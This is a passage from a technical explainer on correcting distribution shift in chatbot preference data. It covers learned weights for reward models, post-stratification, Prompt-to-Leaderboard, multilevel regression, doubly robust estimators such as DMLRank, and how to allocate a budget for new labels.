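The weights can also be tuned to a target other than a loss. In another test, Driss and colleagues tuned them so that the reward model's average scores would rank chatbots in the same order as human votes. Across nine splits with held-out chatbots, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. However, a model trained directly on the ranking measure did worse than one trained on ordinary comparisons.

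### Prompts, responses and labels shift together

The STEM data differs from Arena's in three ways. Its prompts are more technical, other models wrote the responses, and the labels come from qualified annotators or checked answers instead of anonymous visitors. Learned weights may correct for all three. No arm weights by prompt share alone or keeps only Arena's mathematics and coding votes, so we can't tell from the STEM result's fall from 0.6631 to 0.5572 how much a better mix of prompts would achieve.

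Suppose visitors choose the longer answer to 65% of coding questions, while qualified annotators choose it for 50%. Prompt weights could limit the pool to coding questions, but longer answers would still win 65% of the time. Learned weights could bring that down to 50% by counting each vote for the shorter answer 1.86 times as much as a vote for the longer one. The model would then reproduce the annotators' average preference, which helps if they are better judges of code but not if the aim was to learn what visitors want.

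Experiments with machine-made labels support the idea that learned weights correct more than the prompt mix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabelled Arena comparisons and agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. Driss and colleagues then combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 Gemini labels. Both sets were random samples from the same pool, so the only systematic difference between them was who judged the comparisons. Adding the Gemini labels didn't help without weights, but with learned weights the mixture beat human votes alone on the Expert target.

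Le and colleagues show how closely the three shifts are tied together in public datasets. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on each of three helpfulness datasets, using the datasets' own labels. The last column gives the accuracy of the HelpSteer3 model on all three:

| Dataset | Average prompt, in tokens | Average preferred response, in tokens | Labels | Model trained on this dataset | Model trained on HelpSteer3 |
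|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | Graded by several people | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | GPT-4 ratings | 77.3% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 162 | 56 | One response or the other, chosen by a person | 72.6% | 61.0% |

The HelpSteer3 model loses 18.3 points when it is tested on Anthropic's data. A model trained on Anthropic's data gets only 72.6%, so 6.7 of those points reflect a harder or noisier test. The other 11.6 come from training on a different dataset. That loss averaged 5.2 points over all the transfers Le and colleagues tried, including harmlessness datasets. In data like these, a weight based on prompt length would also favour certain response lengths and labelling rules.

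Karouzos and colleagues found small differences between engineering and cooking questions, which shared a site and a format. This suggests that topic matters less than the other two shifts, but the evidence is weak because cooking may resemble engineering more than Arena's prompts resemble competition mathematics.

Driss and colleagues also prove that weighting can fail to help when only the inputs shift. They analyse a linear model with two informative features and many weak ones, with correct labels in both domains. The weak features shrink the coefficients the model learns, and selecting records can move the resulting error from one informative feature's coefficient to the other's. If the second feature hardly varies in the target, moving the error to its coefficient makes the target loss tend to zero. If both features vary equally, no selection beats training on everything. This agrees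 with Shimodaira's theory, in which weights help only when the model has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets of records, which metagradient descent doesn't provide.

### Overfitting the target set

Tuning 155,577 weights on 3,000 target comparisons makes it easy to fit chance patterns in the target set. For example, if the longer response wins 40% of comparisons about everyday advice in general, it could easily win 45 of 100 such comparisons in the target set by chance. With enough updates, the weights would push the model towards 45% instead of 40%.

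This happened with the Expert target. When Driss and colleagues used the full Arena pool, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones worsened it while lowering the target loss. They saw notable overfitting again with pools of 70,000 and 110,000 comparisons that included suspected bot votes. For STEM, which had more than twice as many target comparisons, the test loss improved almost steadily from one run to the next.

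Stopping training early helps, but 100 comparisons give only a rough estimate of when to stop. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.4 across comparisons, its average over 100 has a standard error of 0.04, about the size of the gap between learned weights and TRAK. Some of that error cancels out because every stage of training is evaluated on the same 100 comparisons. The embedding rule reduces the number of free parameters to 4,609, which is still more than the number of Expert comparisons.

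A model can also fit the target domain well but get worse elsewhere. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that poorly calibrated weights may emphasise narrow signals and weaken broader generalisation. Driss and colleagues report losses only for the target domains, so their results don't show whether a model tuned for STEM became worse at judging letters or travel plans.

### Curated targets and real traffic

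Neither target is a representative sample of users' prompts. About 5.5% of Arena's preference data qualifies as expert, so a random sample of 3,000 comparisons would contain about 165 expert ones. The choice of target affects which answers the reward model learns to prefer. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of votes up to December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were within five points of each other on general prompts, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts, which corresponds to winning about 65% of their direct comparisons.

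A random sample of traffic would contain every kind of prompt in the right proportion, but few examples of rare kinds. It would also be noisier than STEM. A mathematical solution is right or wrong, so a perfect reward model could get close to zero loss on it. Judges disagree about responses to ordinary requests, and if two of them agree 73% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.44. The possible improvement is therefore smaller, and tuning has more noise to fit.

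The team would also have to decide who judges the traffic sample, because learned weights pull the model towards those people's preferences. Post-stratification weights depend only on the prompts, so the choice of judges can't affect them.

### Arena and Hiddenweights

All seven authors work for one of two companies with an interest in the result. Four are at Arena, which supplied the votes. The other three are at Hiddenweights, which offers to automate AI training, including data mixing and reward modelling, and is looking for early customers. One of the three, Andrew Ilyas, co-founded Hiddenweights and is its chief scientist.

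Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, and LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists expert-level data among its customers' wants. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Both companies benefit if a small expert set and a tuning method can make noisy public votes valuable.

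That is a reason to want a comparison with post-stratification, which a team can do for itself in a few minutes. It doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, and outsiders can repeat much of the work because the 155,577 votes are public.

### The missing comparison

A fair test would use one random sample of deployment traffic for every method. A team could draw about 6,600 prompts, one per conversation, have current models answer them and have people compare the answers. It could use 3,000 comparisons for tuning, 600 for deciding when to stop and 3,000 for testing. The training pool would be the same in every arm:

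| Arm | What a record's weight can depend on | Shifts it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Nothing | None |
| Post-stratified | Task, language and difficulty of the prompt | Prompt mix, on these traits |
| Learned from prompts | The prompt's embedding | Prompt mix, including traits nobody listed |
| Learned from whole records | The prompt, both responses and the choice | Prompts, responses and labels |

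The post-stratified arm needs only the prompts in the tuning sample. To keep the budgets equal, the post-stratified and unweighted arms should add the 3,000 judged comparisons to their training data. The learned arms should be free to split their 3,000 between tuning and training. Arena's releases already include tags for mathematics, coding, creative writing and hard prompts. But the team should relabel both datasets with one classifier, because LMArena found that the share of prompts tagged as instruction following fell sharply when it switched to a stricter classifier.

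Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds. If the difference between two models' losses on the same comparison has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average difference over 3,000 test comparisons has a standard error of about 0.004. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.01, a quarter of the gap between learned weights and TRAK. The team should also report the loss for each kind of prompt, in case the average improves while the loss on one kind gets worse.

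If post-stratification did about as well as the learned weights, the team could stop paying for a judged target set. If the prompt-only rule clearly won, that would suggest the listed traits had missed something, perhaps the purpose of a request. If only the whole-record rule did well, the problem would be in the responses or the labels, and the team might do better to spend the money on new comparisons than on any weights.

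## Ranking models for a chosen mix of prompts

A team that only wants to know which model to release or buy needs to estimate how often each model wins on the team's own prompts, and doesn't have to train anything on its comparisons. Survey methods were designed for this kind of estimate.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its coding comparisons against model B and 45% of its writing comparisons. If coding makes up 60% of the prompts and writing the rest, A wins 54% overall and ranks first. If coding makes up 20%, A wins 48% and ranks second. The order flips at the coding share $s$ that solves

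$$0.60\,s+0.45\,(1-s)=0.50,$$

which is one third. The team therefore doesn't need an exact target to choose between these models. In the earlier calculations, technical requests were 5% or 21% of ChatGPT's traffic, depending on whether coding tools counted. Both figures are below a third, so B would rank first either way.

### How much real rankings move

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 on 53 models in *Who Defines "Best"?*. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. Over 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. A target based on a company's own traffic would give these greetings very little weight.

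They then ranked the models separately within each of 53 categories. The rank correlation with the overall leaderboard was above 0.93 in the most typical categories, such as home maintenance, but only 0.60 in data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

With 53 models and 53 categories, chance will produce some big jumps, but it can't easily explain why minimax-m1 won 138 of its 168 decided mathematics comparisons.

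When the prompts are all of one kind, the mix of topics may hardly matter. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on building data dashboards, with an AI judge choosing the winners. Giving every topic equal weight changed the ranking only by swapping two models whose scores were too close to separate.

Post-stratifying a leaderboard requires categories that don't overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes that Arena's tags often put one prompt in several categories, so they can't be used directly for post-stratification. Jung and colleagues avoided the overlap by sorting the prompts into 400 separate clusters and grouping those. They also built a tool that lets users set the weight of each category and see the new ranking. A model's maker could adjust the weights until its model ranks first, so a team should choose its mix before looking at the results.

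### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

Narrow categories have too few votes for a ranking of their own. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries in SQL, a database language, are 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and that a stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total to get that many SQL votes.

Their method predicts a leaderboard for each prompt instead. They replaced the output layer of a language model so that it reads a prompt $z$ and returns one Bradley-Terry score $\theta_m(z)$ for every chatbot $m$. It never sees the chatbots' responses. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 chatbots. To rank chatbots for a company, the method takes $N$ of the company's prompts and averages the predicted win rates:

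$$\hat p_{AB}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\theta_A(z_j)-\theta_B(z_j)\big).$$

It then fits one Bradley-Terry score per chatbot to these averages. The company doesn't need votes on its own prompts or a list of categories.

Averaging the scores directly can rank models differently from averaging their win rates. Suppose model A scores 3 points higher than model B on 30% of prompts, where it wins 95% of the time, and 1 point lower on the other 70%, where it wins 27% of the time. A's average score is 0.2 points higher, but it wins only 47% of comparisons. A company that cares how often users prefer each model should average the win rates.

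On 41,507 held-out votes, the prompt-specific scores predicted winners much better than the overall leaderboard. Frick and colleagues also sent each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. The best of four such routers scored 25 points above the strongest single chatbot on Arena, a lead equivalent to winning about 54% of direct comparisons.

For Chinese prompts and for mathematics, averaging the model's predictions over 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking close to the one from real votes. That is far fewer than 3,000 prompts, but the model had already learned from many Arena votes on similar prompts. The test prompts also came from Arena, so the result doesn't show how well the method would rank chatbots for a hospital or a law firm. A router also did well on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, which suggests that some of what the model learned carries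 over to other prompts.

The predictions describe what Arena's voters would choose, so changing the mix of prompts does not correct the voters' mistakes. Jung and colleagues found that when exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics question was correct, voters picked it only 74% of the time.

### Multilevel regression and the Xbox poll

Survey statisticians deal with thin cells in a similar way, using multilevel regression with post-stratification, the method Gelman recommended for the Daybreak poll. For a yes/no outcome, a simple version of the regression is

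$$\log\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}=\beta_0+a_{\text{age}(h)}+a_{\text{sex}(h)}+a_{\text{state}(h)}+\dots,\qquad a_{\text{age}}\sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{age}}).$$

Each trait has its own spread $\sigma$, which has the same role as $\tau$ in the earlier partial-pooling formula. An estimate for women over 65 in Ohio combines effects fitted to data from all women, all people over 65 and everyone in Ohio, even if no such woman took part.

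*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues) tested this on a poll run on the Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

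The team used eight traits: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Their combinations define 176,256 cells, half of them for women. The sample had only about 24,000 women, so at least 64,000 of the women's cells were empty and ordinary post-stratification was impossible.

The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points and the mean error was 2.5. The estimate for women over 65 was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. Estimates for some larger groups were less accurate. For example, the model overstated white moderates' support for Obama by 7 points.

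The sample's size helped. Correcting for sex alone gives women a weight of 7.6 and has a design effect of about 4.2, but still leaves the equivalent of 81,000 people. Including party and past vote among the traits probably helped more. A model with only age and sex would have been a harder test of the method.

This evidence also comes from only one election, and the team published its analysis after the result was known. To limit the advantage of hindsight, the team took the cell shares from the 2008 exit polls. *Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) later reported forecasts from single polls of this type that were at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls. Past-vote weighting gave weak results in 2024, which is a reason not to expect this accuracy every time.

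The multilevel model can also be read as a way of setting weights. In a simple case, Gelman shows that it is roughly equivalent to giving each record the weight

$$w_h\approx k_h\,\frac{t_h}{d_h}+(1-k_h)\times 1,$$

where $k_h$ is the fraction of its own average that a cell keeps. The rare prompt type from the earlier example had a full weight of 20 and kept 80% of its average, so its weight becomes 16.2.

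Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses the text of the prompt instead of the cells. It can use distinctions that nobody listed, but it has no explicit rule for how much to trust the data where there is little of it, and its average has no reliable margin of error.

### Adding a weighted correction

If a model overrates A on writing prompts, averaging its predictions over more writing prompts repeats the mistake. Weighted votes avoid this problem, but they depend on having the right weights. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. With $N_t$ target prompts $x_j$ and $N_s$ labelled records $(x_i,y_i)$, it is

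$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t}\hat m(x_j)+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\hat w(x_i)\,\big[y_i-\hat m(x_i)\big].$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the predicted chance that A wins on prompt $x$, $y_i$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $\hat w$ is the estimated importance weight. The first term averages the predictions over the target. The second measures the prediction errors where votes exist and reweights them to the target. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this form to correct ratings by language models acting as human raters.

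Let $t(x)$ and $d(x)$ be a prompt's probability in the target and the data, and $m(x)$ the true chance that A wins. On average, the estimate is wrong by

$$\sum_x\big[d(x)\,\hat w(x)-t(x)\big]\,\big[m(x)-\hat m(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is zero if the weights are right, and the second is zero if the prediction is right, so only one of the two has to be right. When both are slightly wrong, their errors are multiplied together, and the product is often close to zero.

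In the two-model example, coding makes up 60% of the data and 20% of the target, and A's true win rate on the target is 48%. Suppose a flawed predictor predicts that A's win rate is 65% on coding and 55% on writing, and the weights are slightly wrong, as if coding were 30% of the target.

| Estimate of A's win rate | Right weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes only | 48% | 49.5% |
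| Flawed prediction only | 57% | 57% |
| Flawed prediction with correction | 48% | 48.5% |
| Correct prediction with correction | 48% | 48% |

If the prompts came from only two labelled tasks, a team could get the weights right by counting the target prompts in each. For free-text prompts, it has to estimate the weights, which can introduce errors. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) explains that these errors don't affect the first term because it averages over the target prompts and so needs no weights.

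Each record's prediction must come from a network trained only on other records. A network that had memorised the votes would predict them all correctly, so the correction would be zero even if the network predicted badly on new prompts.

The gain in precision is usually modest. In the Arena experiment described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. If wins are evenly split, that is a correlation of 0.36, so Gemini's choice would explain about 13% of the variance in the votes. Even with unlimited machine judgements on target prompts, the team could reach the same precision with only about an eighth fewer human labels.

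The prediction and the weights can each be correct only with respect to the information in the text, so neither can distinguish the student from the database engineer in the earlier example. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that adjusting for what a language model can read corrects only part of a shift.

### DMLRank

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to whole leaderboards with a method called DMLRank. Twenty chatbots form 190 pairs, but a typical Arena prompt has a vote on only one. DMLRank predicts the result for every pair on every prompt and, where a vote exists, adds the prediction's error divided by $\pi_{jk}(x)$, the chance that pair $(j,k)$ would get a vote on that prompt. This is inverse-propensity weighting, as in the Yahoo song ratings, but applied to prediction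 errors.

In its standard form, DMLRank averages over the prompts in the dataset, so it ranks chatbots for the site's visitors. A team with a different target has to average the predictions over its own prompts and add a density ratio $\hat w(x)$ to the correction. For the win rate of $j$ over $k$, this gives

$$\hat\theta_{jk}=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\text{ in target}}\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\text{ in data}}\hat w(x_i)\,\frac{S_{i,jk}}{\hat\pi_{jk}(x_i)}\,\big[y_{i,jk}-\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)\big],$$

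where $\hat\mu_{jk}$ is the predicted win rate and $S_{i,jk}$ is 1 if people judged that pair on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the same two weights to evaluate predictions when the target differs from the data and only some records have labels. Averaging the win rates of $j$ over all its opponents gives its Borda score, one of three kinds of score that DMLRank supports.

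Frauen and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true scores. With 1,000 prompts and Borda scores, the correction cut the error from 0.38 to 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores in 94% of runs, compared with 17% when using predictions alone. Across all score types and sample sizes, the correction reduced the error by about half to two thirds. The intervals for Bradley-Terry scores were somewhat too narrow and contained the true scores in 85% to 90% of runs.

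Bradley-Terry scores are harder to estimate because they depend on log-odds, which are not a linear function of the win rate. If the true win rate is 60%, its log-odds are 0.41. Even with perfect weights and unlimited votes, the corrected estimate is 0.40 when the predicted win rate is 65%, and 0.14 when it is 80%. Win rate estimates therefore stay correct if only the predictions or only the weights are wrong, but this holds only approximately for Bradley-Terry scores.

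They also applied DMLRank to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts with one vote each, about 174 votes per pair of chatbots. The rankings largely agreed with an earlier published ranking. Using predictions alone gave similar scores but intervals of almost zero width, which were surely too narrow. Because the true ranking is unknown, this test shows that the method runs on real data, but not that it is more accurate there. The method also becomes unstable when some pairs are rarely compared, because dividing by a tiny $\pi$ produces a huge weight.

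### Where to spend money on new labels

A team with some money left can buy comparisons on fresh traffic instead of stretching old ones. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a survey's interviews between groups. One more label in cell $h$ lowers the variance of the overall estimate by about $t_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. The best plan makes that gain per dollar equal in every cell, so with a cost of $c_h$ per label the number of labels should satisfy

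$$n_h\;\propto\;\frac{t_h\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}.$$

For win rates, $\sigma_h$ varies little, from 0.50 when the models are evenly matched to 0.46 when one wins 70% of the time. The allocation of labels therefore depends mostly on target shares and prices. A cell whose labels cost four times as much as those in other cells should get half as many labels as it would based on its target share alone.

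DMLRank has a similar rule for choosing which pair to judge on which prompt. The probability of buying a vote is proportional to $\sqrt{a_{jk}(x)/c_{jk}}$, where $a_{jk}(x)$ is large when judges are likely to disagree and the vote strongly affects the scores. Every pair has at least a minimum probability of being judged. For a new target, the correction multiplies each error by $w(x)$, so the square root should be multiplied by $w(x)$ as well.

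In simulations, the rule lowered the squared error by only 4% to 15% compared with choosing at random. The confidence intervals overlapped for all three kinds of score, so the advantage could be due to chance. When votes are about equally noisy everywhere, such a rule can help only a little, and getting the target shares right probably matters more.

The rare prompt type from the earlier example shows how much the target shares can matter. It makes up 1% of 10,000 comparisons and 20% of traffic, which leaves an effective sample size of about 2,150. The number of rare records $n_r$ that would bring it back to 10,000 solves

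$$\frac{0.20^2}{n_r}+\frac{0.80^2}{9{,}900}=\frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

which gives 1,131, or about 1,030 more than the team has. Suppose specialists charge \$20 for a rare comparison and other comparisons cost \$5. Three ways of reaching the same precision, all of which keep the old data, would cost:

| What the team buys | New labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More data with the old mix | 36,500 | \$188,000 |
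| A random sample of traffic | 3,530 | \$28,200 |
| Rare prompts only | 1,030 | \$20,600 |

At these prices, Neyman's rule gives a ratio of one rare record to every eight others. The team should therefore buy only rare prompts until it has about 1,240 of them, then buy both kinds. These numbers are for one pair of models and assume independent judges. A stable ranking of many chatbots on the rare type would need the 3,000 to 5,000 votes that Frick and colleagues estimate for SQL.

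Fresh labels can also reduce bias within cells. If the 100 old records overstate A's win rate on the rare type by 10 points, they add 2 points of error to the fully weighted estimate. After the team buys 1,030 new rare-type records from real traffic, the old ones add less than 0.2 points. The other 9,900 records are still old, and 80% of any error in their average carries into the estimate. The random sample costs \$7,600 more than buying only rare prompts, but about 2,800 of its comparisons would be of the other types. Those would estimate A's true win rate on these types with a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is precise enough to detect a bias of several points in the old data.
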